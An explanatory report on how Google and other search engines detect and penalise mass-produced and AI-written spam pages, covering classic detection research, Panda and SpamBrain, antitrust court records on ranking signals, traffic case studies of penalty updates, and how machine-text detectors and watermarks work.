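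The instruction partly restores the old distinction, because it applies to text from a model but not to text from a careless human writer. But it appears in guidance, and the spam policies still don't list a missing fact-check as a violation. Google would also have trouble telling whether a page had been fact-checked. Gary Illyes, an analyst at Google, has said that content should be "human curated", and Search Engine Journal adds that a "human reviewed" label on a page is not a trustworthy signal. Google can look for errors in the text, but their presence or absence doesn't reliably show whether anyone reviewed the page.

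*Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 2 December that Google had added advice for site owners to check their pages for factual errors, this time regardless of how the pages were written. At ten minutes a page, checking 5,000 pages takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the checker earns $30 an hour, that adds $5 to the cost of a page that may have cost two cents to write. Publishers who ignore the advice avoid this expense, so it will mostly burden honest publishers unless Google can detect and demote pages with errors that checking would have removed.

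### From one hidden fact to another

The old test of whether content was automated was too broad. It covered weather forecasts as well as spam, and Google could limit it only by adding conditions about purpose and value. It was also becoming impossible to apply, because a model's prose can pass for a person's, and "automated" has no clear meaning once a person has rewritten half of a generated draft. Dropping the test also let Google act against worthless pages that people had written by hand.

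But no filter can measure purpose or value directly either. Google could at least check whether software wrote a page if it had access to a log of the page's production. To judge purpose, it would have to know the owner's intentions. Most commercial publishers want both to rank well and to satisfy readers, so the rule depends on which aim is "primary". Value also varies by reader, since a summary that is useless to an expert may help a beginner.

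Suppose two websites use the same model and page layout to publish 5,000 pages each about walking trails. The first belongs to a walking association whose volunteers survey the trails, have the model turn their notes into prose, and check every page. The second belongs to a company that has never surveyed a trail. It collected 5,000 common searches and had the model answer each one from material already online. Only the first site complies with Google's policy, but a detector of machine-written text would provide no good basis for treating them differently.

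Other evidence could distinguish the association's site from the company's. The association's pages contain facts that appear nowhere else, such as a bridge closure last month. But the company could have its model invent a closure, and a filter that rewards new information would reward the invention unless it could check the claim. The choice of subjects is harder to disguise. The association has one page for each trail, including trails that hardly anyone looks up, while the company has six pages on the difficulty of one famous trail because people phrase that question in six ways. The company could merge these pages, but it would lose some of the traffic it wanted.

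A reviewer could also check a sample of pages for mistakes. If one in ten of the company's pages contains a false statement that the reviewer would notice, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such page. If the association makes such a mistake on one page in a hundred, the chance is still 18%, so a single error is weak evidence. The reviewer may find better evidence outside the pages. The association probably has links from local parks and members who visit its site directly, and the company may own 30 similar sites on other subjects.

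None of this evidence is conclusive. A new association may have no links yet and may publish its whole archive in one week, which looks just like mass production. If the company hired someone to correct its pages, the pages would become accurate but remain unoriginal, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether they added value.

### A vague standard or a bright line

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Google chose a standard for scaled content abuse. If it had instead banned sites with more than 1,000 AI-assisted pages, a spammer could run ten sites with 999 pages each. Google's example about hiding scale across several sites suggests that it expected such moves. The ban would also cover the walking association and any dictionary or large shop that used a model for its descriptions. A standard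 lets Google act against a new trick without rewriting the policy first.

The drawback of a vague standard is that honest owners can't tell in advance whether their sites comply. The association can't know whether 5,000 pages are safe, and might publish fewer good ones as a precaution. Reviewers may also apply the standard inconsistently, just as Bevendorff and Wiegmann sometimes disagreed over which review sites were spam. The vagueness also gives Google a great deal of discretion over businesses that depend on it.

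The advantage over spammers is smaller than the wording suggests, because an automated filter can't apply a standard as a judge would. It computes a score and acts above some threshold, so in practice there is a fixed cutoff, which Google keeps secret. A spammer with disposable sites can look for that cutoff by publishing variations and seeing which survive, while an honest publisher who tried this would risk its only site.

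Worked cases could reduce the uncertainty without creating a numerical threshold to aim at. Google already provides them for site reputation abuse, listing the facts that would count for and against each publisher. Its scaled content abuse policy has only five short examples, all of which describe violations.

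## How the classifiers, human raters and penalties work

Google is secretive, but research papers, company statements and the record of the US antitrust case show a good deal about how its systems apply the spam rules to a page. The papers, which describe other search engines in the early 2000s, give exact methods and error rates. The court record covers Google's present systems but omits most of the numbers.

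### Early spam detectors

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, hand-labelled 17,168 English pages from a 2004 crawl by MSN Search, the forerunner of Bing, and found that 13.8% were spam. They then looked for measurable features that distinguished the spam from other pages. Because spammers often repeated popular search terms, the team measured how far a standard compression program could shrink each page. The program replaces repeated passages with references to the first copy, so repetitive pages shrink the most. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Other features included title length, the share of very common words, and how often a page's short word sequences occurred elsewhere in the crawl.

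The best single feature, compression, caught only 28% of the spam. A decision tree, which sorts pages by a series of questions about their features, caught 82%. Ten trees voting together, each trained to focus on pages that earlier trees got wrong, caught 86%. They wrongly flagged 1.3% of the acceptable pages, and about one in eleven of all the pages they flagged was a mistake.

These results came from a single crawl, so no spammer had yet reacted to the detector. The features also fit the spam of the time, which was mostly repeated keywords and random words. A page written by a language model would probably pass most of these tests.

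Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used links instead of text, on the premise that good sites seldom link to bad ones. They started with 31 million sites indexed by AltaVista, an early search engine, and selected those from which a reader could reach much of the web by following links. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and chose 178 as trusted "seeds", each run by an identifiable body such as a government office or a company.

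TrustRank then passes trust along links. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, and some trust disappears at every step. The trust of a site *p* is

t(p) = α Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) d(p)

The sum covers every site *q* that links to *p*, ω(q) is the number of sites that *q* links to, and α is 0.85. The term d(p) is 1/178 for a seed and zero for any other site. If d(p) were the same for all sites, the formula would give ordinary PageRank.

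The researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, divided them again by trust score into groups of the same sizes, and checked a sample by hand. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five trust groups contained almost none. One of the inventors did the checking, which could have biased the result. TrustRank also did not work for new or obscure sites. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so an honest new site received the same trust score as a spam site, zero. Spammers could also gain trust by posting links on respectable message boards or by publishing something useful that attracted links.

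### Panda and the raters' questions

Google's next problem was cheap human writing. Content farms paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic, according to Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer who started Google's page quality team around 2008. His account appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the antitrust case. Search Engine Land quotes Google describing the change from "random gibberish" to shallow text that was "somewhat more like written prose."

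Google responded in February 2011 with an update called Panda. Google first asked outside testers to judge a sample of sites. The questions included whether they would trust the site with a credit card or give their children medicine it prescribed, according to *Matt Cutts and Amit Singhal Share Insider Detail on Panda Update* (tedster, 2011), a forum post that quotes an interview with two senior Google engineers. Google's engineers then trained a classifier to separate the sites people trusted from those they did not. They could apply the classifier to sites nobody had rated, and the ranking system demoted the ones that resembled the distrusted group.

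Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reports that Panda noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. Two months later, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide. When it had high confidence, it also began to use data on which sites people had blocked from their results.

Panda applied a small amount of human judgement to the whole web, but testers gave only their impressions of a site and didn't have to check whether its medical advice was correct. Random mistakes by individual testers largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but mistakes that most testers share remain. If most testers trust sites with a tidy layout and a photograph of a doctor, the classifier will learn to rate such sites highly, and spammers can now generate both features.

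### Penguin, SpamBrain and the helpful content system

Penguin, launched in April 2012, applied the same approach to links. It demoted sites that appeared to have bought or traded links to raise their rank. At first, Google ran it only at intervals, so a site owner who removed bad links could wait more than a year for the next run. Since September 2016, Penguin has run continuously, and it generally ignores suspicious links instead of demoting the whole site they point to. This also gives people less reason to try to sabotage a competitor by buying bad links to its site.

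Google says it introduced SpamBrain, a general machine-learning system for finding spam, in 2018. In December 2022, it began using SpamBrain to find sites that buy links and sites that exist to sell them. Google reported that SpamBrain found nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, though such counts also rise when there is more spam to find.

The helpful content system followed in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Its classifier identified content written mainly to attract visits from search engines and produced a signal for the whole site, so even useful pages could rank lower if the site had a large amount of unhelpful content. Google warned that recovery might take months, because the system had to determine that the unhelpful content had not returned. In March 2024, Google folded the system into its core ranking, which now uses several signals to judge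 helpfulness, so a site owner can no longer trace a fall in traffic to this classifier.

A site-wide signal works well against mass production because publishing more pages does not help the owner escape it. But it also demotes any good pages on the site, and the owner has to guess which pages caused the problem.

### What the court record shows about the scores

After finding Google's monopoly unlawful, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in September 2025 which data the company must share. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes Google's ranking signals as a pyramid. Raw measurements, such as clicks and the words on a page, are at the bottom. Google combines them into more complex signals, and finally into a few top-level ones that determine the page's score.

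Two exhibits give more detail in notes of calls with Kim and with Pandu Nayak, another senior Google engineer, in early 2025. The other participants were Google's lawyers, their consultants and James Allan, a computer scientist who testified for the company. Google wanted to show that shared data would let competitors copy its search engine, so the notes are better evidence of how the signals work than of how easily someone could copy them.

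The U.S. Department of Justice's notes on the Kim call distinguish topicality from quality. Topicality measures how well a page matches a query, using links to the page, the words on it, and how long earlier visitors stayed before returning to the results. Quality, which Google calls Q*, mostly reflects how trustworthy the site is and usually stays the same across queries. PageRank is one input to Q*. Kim described it as measuring distance from a known good source, which sounds closer to TrustRank than to the original PageRank.

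The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) adds that Google uses more than 100 raw signals and combines them by adding up their logarithms with different weights:

top-level signal = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

Under this formula, doubling a raw signal always adds the same amount. If the raw number of links were an input, going from 1,000 links to 2,000 would add only as much as going from 10 to 20. This limits what a spammer can gain by pushing one measure to an extreme, the danger described earlier as the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

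Engineers set most of the signals by hand or with simple statistics, according to Kim. They fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. A small improvement in the measurement changes the signal a great deal near the curve's midpoint but very little at either end. Kim explained that Google prefers such signals because its engineers can see what to fix when one fails. A spammer would want to know the midpoint, since effort well short of it or far beyond it is mostly wasted. Kim said that leaked Google documents named parts of the ranking system but did not include these curves and thresholds.

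Google also avoids ranking pages by predicted clicks alone. Nayak said this is because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor guide to whether people are satisfied. It still uses clicks through Navboost, which records how often people choose each page for a given query.

The spam score is separate from the quality score. The court found that the spam score influences how often Google crawls a page, and that Google tries to keep spam-heavy pages out of its index. The opinion does not explain how Google calculates the score, and the record does not establish how far it depends on users' behaviour. The published parts of the two exhibits do not mention a detector of machine-written text, but both exhibits contain redactions, so Google may have one.

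### What the raters do

Quality raters follow Google's published guidelines to judge how trustworthy a page is and how well a result answers a query. Google can then compare two versions of its ranking system on the same queries and keep the version whose results the raters prefer. A rater's score for a page does not change that page's position.

The court record shows that Google also uses raters' scores to train its ranking systems. It trained RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that finds pages whose meaning matches a query even if the words differ, on search logs and raters' scores. According to Kim's notes, engineers also fit ordinary signals to data that includes raters' labels. So a single Lowest rating does not demote a mass-produced page, but many such ratings can train Google's systems to demote similar pages.

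Google uses raters' judgements as ground truth both to train its systems and to test them. If raters consistently overrate fluent but empty pages, the trained system will do the same, and a test that relies on similar raters will not show the fault. Other evidence, such as user complaints, can reveal it. Google's *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to the UK's competition regulator, reports that the company received over 1,000 user complaints about site reputation abuse before it introduced a policy against the practice. *The role of humans in Google search*, by Cutts, the former head of Google's webspam team, also lists spam reports among the ways people influence results.

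### A spam site's path through Google

If the company with 5,000 machine-written trail pages publishes them all in one week on a new domain, Google may take a long time to crawl some of them. The court found that quality, popularity and spam scores help determine how often Google crawls a page, and a new domain has no reputation.

Google then decides which pages to index. According to a company document cited by the court, removing duplicates helps reduce a trillion links to about 100 billion pages that Google processes for possible indexing. Google also has a financial reason to be selective. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, points out that spam enlarges the collection a search engine has to handle and raises the cost of each query.

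This selection limits mass production even when Google has not identified any spam. If Google indexes only one in ten of the company's pages, the cost per indexed page rises from two cents to 20 cents. The company can see in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners, that the other pages are not indexed, but it may not learn why, and it has no penalty to appeal. The same can happen to an honest new site.

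The 500 indexed pages now compete in the rankings. The company wrote each one to match a particular search, so their topicality may be high. Their quality scores are probably low because few trusted sites link to them, so they are likely to rank well only for obscure queries.

If SpamBrain or another automated system identifies a site as spam, its pages rank lower or disappear from the results, and Google does not notify the owner. If the automated systems miss a spam site, a user's report may lead to a manual action, which Google announces to the owner through Search Console. Google told the UK regulator that, for site reputation abuse, it demotes only the part of the site with outside content and leaves the host's own pages alone.

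The company may also lose its adverts. Google runs a large advertising network, and its publisher policies forbid its adverts on pages that violate the search spam policies. This penalty works even if visitors arrive from social media or another search engine. If Google closed the advertising account of an owner like the one behind the 18 sites in He and Govindan's study, all the sites would lose that income at once.

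| Measure | What it affects | Notice to the owner | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the index | Single pages, or most of a site | A status in Search Console, often without a specific reason | Improve the pages and wait for another crawl |
| Ignoring links | The benefit of suspicious links | None | Earn other links |
| Automated demotion | Pages or whole sites | None | Fix the site and wait, often for months |
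| Manual action | Pages, a section or a whole site | Yes | Fix the fault and request reconsideration |
| Loss of Google adverts | Pages, sites or an advertising account | Usually | Fix the fault and request a review |

The automated measures affect far more pages but give owners less information. Notices would help honest owners correct mistakes, but spammers would also learn from them which experiments had failed.

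### Bing and Kagi

Bing's published rules resemble Google's. They forbid cloaking, keyword stuffing and link schemes, and for years they also listed text generated without active human involvement as grounds for a penalty. Google dropped a similar test in 2024. Bing objected to rented sections of respected sites in 2019, more than four years before Google had a policy on them. Google quotes Bing's statement that the practice "equates to buying ranking signals".

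Less is public about how Bing enforces these rules. Kim said that Microsoft relied more heavily on complex machine-learning systems, whose faults were harder to trace than those in Google's hand-built signals. This is a competitor's opinion, but the trade-off is real. A complex model may find patterns that engineers would miss, while a simpler signal is easier to repair when spammers exploit it.

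Kagi, an ad-free subscription search engine, relies more openly on its users. Its SlopStop feature, launched in November 2025, lets them report results that look like low-value AI-generated content. Kagi checks the reports and lowers the rank of sites that mainly publish such material. On a site with mixed content, it can label a page without demoting the rest of the site.

Users may notice an invented fact or a useless answer that an automated filter misses. But they report only what they see, so spam on an obscure subject can remain until someone searches for it, and they may mistake a fluent page for a good one as easily as a filter does. People could also file false reports, though the subscription makes it expensive to create hundreds of accounts to do so. Because SlopStop looks for AI-generated text, it could penalise the walking association as well as the company, unless Kagi's reviewers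 recognise the value of the volunteers' surveys.

### Whether secrecy protects the filters

Google must share data with qualified competitors, including page addresses, crawl dates and spam scores. In its appeal, described by Search Engine Roundtable, Google argues that spammers could work out parts of its algorithms if a competitor leaked the data or was hacked.

The danger is plausible even though the order does not cover the formula behind the score. With enough scored pages, a spammer could train a model to predict a new page's score, then test thousands of drafts in private and publish only those likely to pass. Now, the spammer has to publish the drafts and wait. Nayak thought that even a few hundred queries with their results would let someone approximate certain signals, but the context of the call is a reason to treat that estimate with caution.

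The judge accounted for some of the risk. The order leaves out the quality and popularity scores and requires only one snapshot of the index data, which will become less useful as Google changes its systems. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, December 2025) explains that recipients must meet security standards, accept audits and qualify again every year. The judge also noted that Google had shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement. The scores also have a legitimate use, since the head of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that they would help it decide which sites to crawl.

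Secrecy also harms honest site owners. SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK* reports complaints from British businesses that Google's rankings are unfair and opaque, that Google gives too little notice of changes, and that they cannot raise their concerns effectively. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) responded with a formal requirement. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) says Google must rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and be more open about how it does so. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 17 December 2026 to comply.

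Outsiders could check Google's demotions without making the scores of individual pages or the thresholds public. An auditor bound to confidentiality could examine 1,000 demoted sites chosen at random. If 30 of them had been demoted by mistake, the error rate for all such demotions would probably be between about 2% and 4%. Google could publish that rate without showing spammers how to pass the filter.

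## What happened to sites and results after penalty updates

Without an audit of that kind, outsiders judge Google's enforcement mainly by comparing a site's search traffic before and after a penalty or an announced update. The comparison usually shows when traffic fell and by how much, but it is weaker evidence of why, and it leaves out similar sites that kept their traffic.

### The "SEO heist" of 2023

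Visits to Exceljet, a site of Microsoft Excel tutorials, began to fall in late 2022. A year later, its owner, David Bruns, learned of a possible reason. Business Insider's *Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era* (2023) reports that Jake Ward, a marketer working for the software startup Causal, had downloaded Exceljet's site map, which listed roughly 1,800 pages, and fed the addresses to AI writing tools, which produced articles on the same subjects. Ward boasted about this on X on 24 November 2023. According to The Decoder's *AI-powered "SEO Heist"* (2023), he published 1,800 articles within hours and claimed 3.6 million visits.

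The post went viral, and Causal's search traffic collapsed soon afterwards. Ahrefs, which sells estimates of websites' traffic, put it at 610,000 visits in early October and 190,000 in mid-December, a fall of 69%. Business Insider gives these as weekly figures, but they are probably monthly. Business Insider also says Causal had reached 200,000 by the start of 2023, and at that rate per week the site would have had more than nine million visits by late November, far more than Ward's total.

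Some experts suspected a manual action. Patrick Stox of Ahrefs could not confirm one, but told Business Insider that hardly anything else could cause such a drop, short of deleting many pages. Google declined to comment. If Google penalised Causal by hand, it acted only after Ward described the scheme in public. Google's automated filters had let the articles rank for months. According to Bruns, Google even chose an article about a nonexistent Excel feature as a "featured snippet", an extract displayed prominently in the results.

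The Decoder points out that the fall left Causal's traffic slightly below its early 2023 level. But Business Insider reports that the site had under 10,000 visits in May 2022, so even after the fall it had about 20 times as much traffic as it did then. Some of that growth may have come from other work on the site.

It is also unclear how much traffic Causal took from Exceljet, whose audience fell from about 2 million users a month in 2022 to just over 1 million in 2023. Bruns had rebuilt the site's technology around the time the decline began, and Google had changed its ranking systems, so either change may have contributed. A recovery at Exceljet after Causal's traffic fell would have been better evidence that Causal had taken its users, but Business Insider published its account within weeks of that fall, probably too early to show one.

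### The 40% and 45% figures

Google acted on a much larger scale in March 2024. On 26 April, a week after the changes finished rolling out, it announced in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that low-quality, unoriginal content in search results had fallen by 45%, more than the 40% it had forecast.

Google credited this reduction to "this update and our previous efforts", and it had been adjusting its ranking systems for this purpose since 2022. Some of the improvement may therefore have come before March 2024.

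Google did not publish the starting share of poor pages, the searches it sampled or how it judged the pages. A 45% reduction could mean that poor pages fell from 20 in every 100 results to 11, or from two to about one. The figure also does not count any good pages that disappeared along with the bad ones, so Google could have reached 45% while demoting many legitimate sites.

Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the different measures, because Google launched a core update, a spam update and its new spam policies on the same day, 5 March, and human reviewers issued many manual actions in the days that followed. The spam update took 15 days to roll out and the core update took 45. Owners who received a notice knew that a reviewer had penalised their site, but anyone without a notice could only guess which measure had affected a site.

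### The manual actions of March 2024

The largest published sample of these penalties comes from Originality.ai, which sells a detector of AI-written text. For *Can Google Detect and Does it Penalize AI Content* (2024), the company searched Google for about 79,500 sites that carried adverts from the networks Mediavine, Raptive and Ezoic. If a site had no pages left in the index but had received search traffic in February, the company assumed that Google had imposed a manual action. It found 1,446 such sites, or 1.8%.

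This is a reasonable way to find penalised sites, though a site can also vanish because of a technical fault or because its owner blocks Google. The three networks set minimum standards, so the sample probably excludes much of the worst spam, and the share of penalised sites could be higher elsewhere.

The company then ran its own detector on the sites. It started with 14 that people had named on X, and found that all of them had some AI-written articles and that half had over 90%. A larger check covered the 175 removed sites with the most traffic. The detector flagged more than 5% of the articles on 151 of them, and at least 95% on 51. The 5% threshold is low for a detector that may wrongly flag up to 3% of human writing. At that rate, a site with 25 articles, the fewest the company accepted, would have a 17% chance of crossing the threshold if people had written them all.

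A more serious weakness is that the company did not run the same check on sites that stayed in the index, so it had no comparison group. Suppose the removed sites as a whole resembled the 175, so that about 420 of the 1,446 were almost entirely machine-written. If the full sample contained 500 such sites, Google removed 84% of them. If it contained 8,000, Google removed 5% and left about 7,600 in the index. The data fit both cases. The company accepted that its findings would not suggest AI text played a part in the removals if the rest of Google's results contained just as much of it.

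Search Engine Journal's *Google's March 2024 Core Update Impact* (2024) reports a second count, in which the SEO practitioner Ian Nuttall found 837 of 49,345 sites (1.7%) missing. The two samples may overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nuttall estimated that the missing sites had received 20.7 million search visits a month and earned $446,552 from adverts. That is about two cents a visit, roughly what He and Govindan paid to generate a page, so on these estimates a single visit could cover the cost of generating a page.

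Glenn Gabe, a consultant who helps sites recover from Google updates, followed 1,000 of the removed sites and found that none had returned after two weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sites Hit By March 2024 Pure Spam Manual Actions Not Recovering* (2024). Nuttall had already seen several sites reappear, but Gabe tracked only sites penalized for "pure spam", Google's label for the most blatant violations. These sites fared far worse than Causal, which kept almost a third of its traffic.

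### The spam updates of 2025 and 2026

Google released one spam update in 2025 and four in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo (2026) gives their dates in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*. The last column shows the number of days from the start of one update to the start of the next.

| Spam update | Start | End | Length | Days since the previous start |
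|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 August | 22 September | 27 days | |
| March 2026 | 24 March | 25 March | 19.5 hours | 210 |
| June 2026 | 24 June | 26 June | about 2 days | 92 |
| August 2026 | 18 August | 21 August | 2 to 3 days | 55 |
| September 2026 | 24 September | 8 October | 13 days 16 hours | 37 |

Google has released little information about the effects of these updates. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026) notes that Google would not disclose what share of searches the March update affected, though it had published that figure for Panda in 2011. The March update did not target link spam or site reputation abuse, so scaled content abuse is one of several possible targets.

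An update's length is a poor guide to its severity. The March spam update was the fastest on record and the September one took about 17 times as long, but Google called both "normal" and gave no reason for the difference. According to Rijo, a Google analyst's slide from October still listed spam updates as taking one to two days.

A long rollout also makes the effects harder to trace. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, identified three waves of ranking changes, on 25–27 September, 30 September and 4–6 October. Schwartz cautioned that these changes can be attributed to the spam update only if Google changed nothing else during those two weeks.

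### Four sites that fell in August 2026

*Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), from Gabe's consultancy GSQi, describes four unnamed sites. The first covered a subject on which bad advice can seriously harm readers. Software had built its pages for many countries by filling templates from a database, and the only other text on them was AI-generated. After the update, the site no longer ranked at all for more than 200,000 queries.

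The second site copied product listings from Amazon and earned a commission on sales. A detector rated the long passages beneath the listings as almost certainly AI-written. The site lost all its rankings for over 14,000 queries.

The third site had more than 1.5 million pages in Google's index. About 85% were template pages with a photograph and facts widely available online, but the site also had user contributions that looked genuine to Gabe. The fall affected several sections, which fits the site-wide signals described earlier.

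The fourth site had over 250,000 pages, many of which did not contain what people had searched for, and its main links led to another, riskier site. The fourth site dropped in the results or disappeared from them for close to 25,000 queries, and Gabe was surprised that Google had not removed it altogether.

Query counts can make these losses look larger or smaller than they were. A site might lose 200,000 rare queries that each brought one visitor a year, or 14,000 that supplied most of its income. All four cases are sites that Gabe found because they had fallen or whose owners asked for help, so the cases can't show how many similar sites kept their rankings.

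These cases cast some doubt on the idea that Google was looking for AI text as such. All four sites had huge numbers of pages of little use to anyone, but GSQi reports AI writing on only the first two. Gabe had also seen many sites like the Amazon one fall during Panda, years before ChatGPT.

### Forecasts of a large update

Outsiders who understand what Google penalises should be able to predict its next update. On 4 October, Ray (2026) forecast in *Prediction* that a huge update would target mass-produced AI content, fake authors and attempts to manipulate AI answers. Ray argued that Google tends to revise its guidance before a major update and had just done so, telling publishers to check AI-written text by hand and calling fake authors a form of deception. Gary Illyes of Google had also said that scaled content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam.

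Google released a core update 37 days later, on 10 November. But Ray had set no deadline, so the forecast was almost certain to come true. If core updates came at random, averaging three a year, the chance of at least one would be 53% in any three months and 95% in a year. An autumn update was perhaps more likely than that, since Google had not released one since May.

Rijo recounts that Ray made a similar forecast in December 2025, predicting major action against AI content in 2026. The March spam update came three months later, which gives some reason to trust Ray's forecasts, but Google did not confirm that the update was aimed at AI content.

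*96.8% Chance Of A Panda-Style Update Within A Month* (Taylor, 2026), published on 15 October, was a forecast with a deadline, and the core update began 26 days later. On 3 December, Taylor declared in *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (2026) that this was the predicted update. The timing was right, but one success can't show whether the probability should have been 96.8% or 60%, and Taylor also decided whether the update counted as "Panda-style".

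Google's description gives little support to either forecast. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*, Google called the update "a regular update" to show relevant content "from all types of sites". Core updates don't target rule-breaking, so a site can lose its position simply because Google now prefers another one.

Even the size of the update is uncertain. Gabe (2026), in *Twas The Core Before Core*, called it powerful and found that most affected sites began to rise or fall on 13 and 14 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, saw a quieter reaction than usual from site owners and less movement in rank-tracking tools, but suspected that Google was partly blocking those tools. Gabe also distrusted them and relied on Search Console data, which outsiders can see only if a site's owner shares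 it.

*Google's Core Update Saw Blog Traffic Fall As Store Pages Gained* (Southern, 2026) reports that in the first two weeks of the update, one agency's clients saw their blog posts lose rankings while their product and category pages gained clicks. This would fit a campaign against mass-produced articles, but the period also led up to the Christmas shopping season, when more people look for products. Google also upgraded Search with a new AI model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, during the update (Schwartz, 2026, *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report*). Better AI answers could take clicks from blog posts, though they would not explain why the posts ranked lower.

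A core update followed both forecasts, but no published evidence shows that it hit Ray's targets harder than other sites. A fair test would have required naming a group of such sites in October, along with similar sites that did not use those methods, and comparing the two groups in December.

### How to separate an update from other causes

A before-and-after record is most convincing when many unrelated sites lose traffic within hours of each other. A redesign or a broken server can ruin one site's traffic, but it wouldn't affect hundreds of sites on the same day. The evidence is much weaker for a single site, partly because another change to Search could have caused the drop. Google's *How we update Search to improve your results* reports thousands of changes to Search a year. Even at 2,000 a year, more than 70 would fall within any two-week rollout.

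A comparison group deals with most of these problems. Suppose 100 sites with mass-produced pages lose 40% of their search traffic during an update, and 100 sites of similar age, size and subject lose 15%. Seasonal demand and AI answers probably affect both groups, so the update would account for about 25 of the 40 percentage points. The estimate could still be wrong if something else affected only one group, such as an advertising network closing the mass producers' accounts.

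Researchers also have to choose the sites before an update. If they start with sites that fell in the rankings, they will find a fall whatever its cause, and they will miss the sites that kept their rankings. Studies of recovery have the same problem. GSQi reports that sites can recover over several months if their owners remove the spam and publish better material, but some might have recovered without those changes, and owners who abandon a penalised site and open a new one are never counted among the failures.

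Google has recently made such a study easier. On 24 November, it gave advance notice of a *December 2026 core update* (2026), which focuses on complex questions and personalised results. Gabe attributes the early notice largely to the new British rules on fair ranking. Researchers now have time to choose sites and record their traffic before the update starts.

### What shorter gaps between updates mean

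The gaps between spam updates shrank steadily from 210 days to 37 in little over a year, but the pattern did not last. By 2 December, 69 days after the September update began, Schwartz's monthly report listed no fifth spam update. The earlier trend may well reflect a real change in Google's behaviour, because four gaps in random order would shrink steadily only one time in 24.

Comparing 2026 with 2025 also exaggerates the trend, because 2025 had unusually few spam updates. Rijo counts 15 since June 2021. One came in 2025 and four in 2026, which leaves ten for the three and a half years before 2025, or almost three a year. Four in 2026 is somewhat more than usual.

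More frequent updates could mean that Google is fixing weaknesses in its filters faster, or that spammers are finding them faster. GSQi compares spam updates to software patches, which Google releases when spam ranks well despite its usual systems. On that view, a run of updates suggests that those systems are missing spam, as well as that Google is working to stop it. Gabe links the recent increase in updates to companies trying to appear in AI answers, which would mean that Google is responding to a new incentive to spam.

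The number of updates matters less than the share of spam each one removes. Suppose that spam sites open at random times and that only announced updates can remove them. If updates come 92 days apart and each removes every spam site, a site lasts 46 days on average. If updates come every 37 days but each removes only half of the remaining spam sites, the average rises to about 56 days. Spammers would have longer to earn money even though Google was updating its filters two and a half times as often. In reality, Google's filters also work between updates, so many sites disappear sooner.

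The case reports suggest that incomplete detection is a large part of the problem. Ray identifies mass-produced AI content as the most common fault among the sites that fell throughout 2026, so successive updates demoted the same kind of spam. Either many of these sites survived the earlier updates or new ones quickly replaced them. The Amazon site in Gabe's August cases ranked for thousands of queries using a method that Google had been demoting since 2011.

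## Tests of detectors on machine-written text

Google has not disclosed whether it uses a detector of machine-written text, but researchers can test publicly available ones. The best of these make very few mistakes on unedited text from current models, but they become less reliable once a person or another program has revised the text. None of them measures whether a page is worth reading.

### How detectors work

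Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and tends to write the likely ones. The simplest detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) averages the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text's tokens. A high average suggests machine writing. The method needs no training examples, but it can fail because people also write predictable prose, such as recipes and legal notices, and an odd prompt can make a model write unpredictable prose. Binoculars, another detector, uses two models to adjust for odd prompts. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first.

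To build a trained classifier, developers show a neural network many texts labelled as human or machine-written and adjust it until it can separate them. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram both work this way. Pangram's developers match human texts with similar ones from a language model, so that the network can't separate them by subject alone. A classifier may miss text from a model released after its training, so its developers have to keep updating it.

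A watermark is a pattern that the developer of a language model puts into the model's output. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the one in Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model normally picks at random among several plausible next words. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the key can count how often the words match it.

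Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives an example with eight places where another word would have worked as well. Seven of the eight words match the key in the watermarked version, and four match in an ordinary one. If each word in ordinary text has an even chance of matching, at least seven of eight will match by luck about 3.5% of the time. The chance of getting at least 70 matches in 80 places by luck is below one in 100 billion. Short passages therefore give weak evidence, as do factual passages in which only one word is correct. A complete rewrite removes the watermark.

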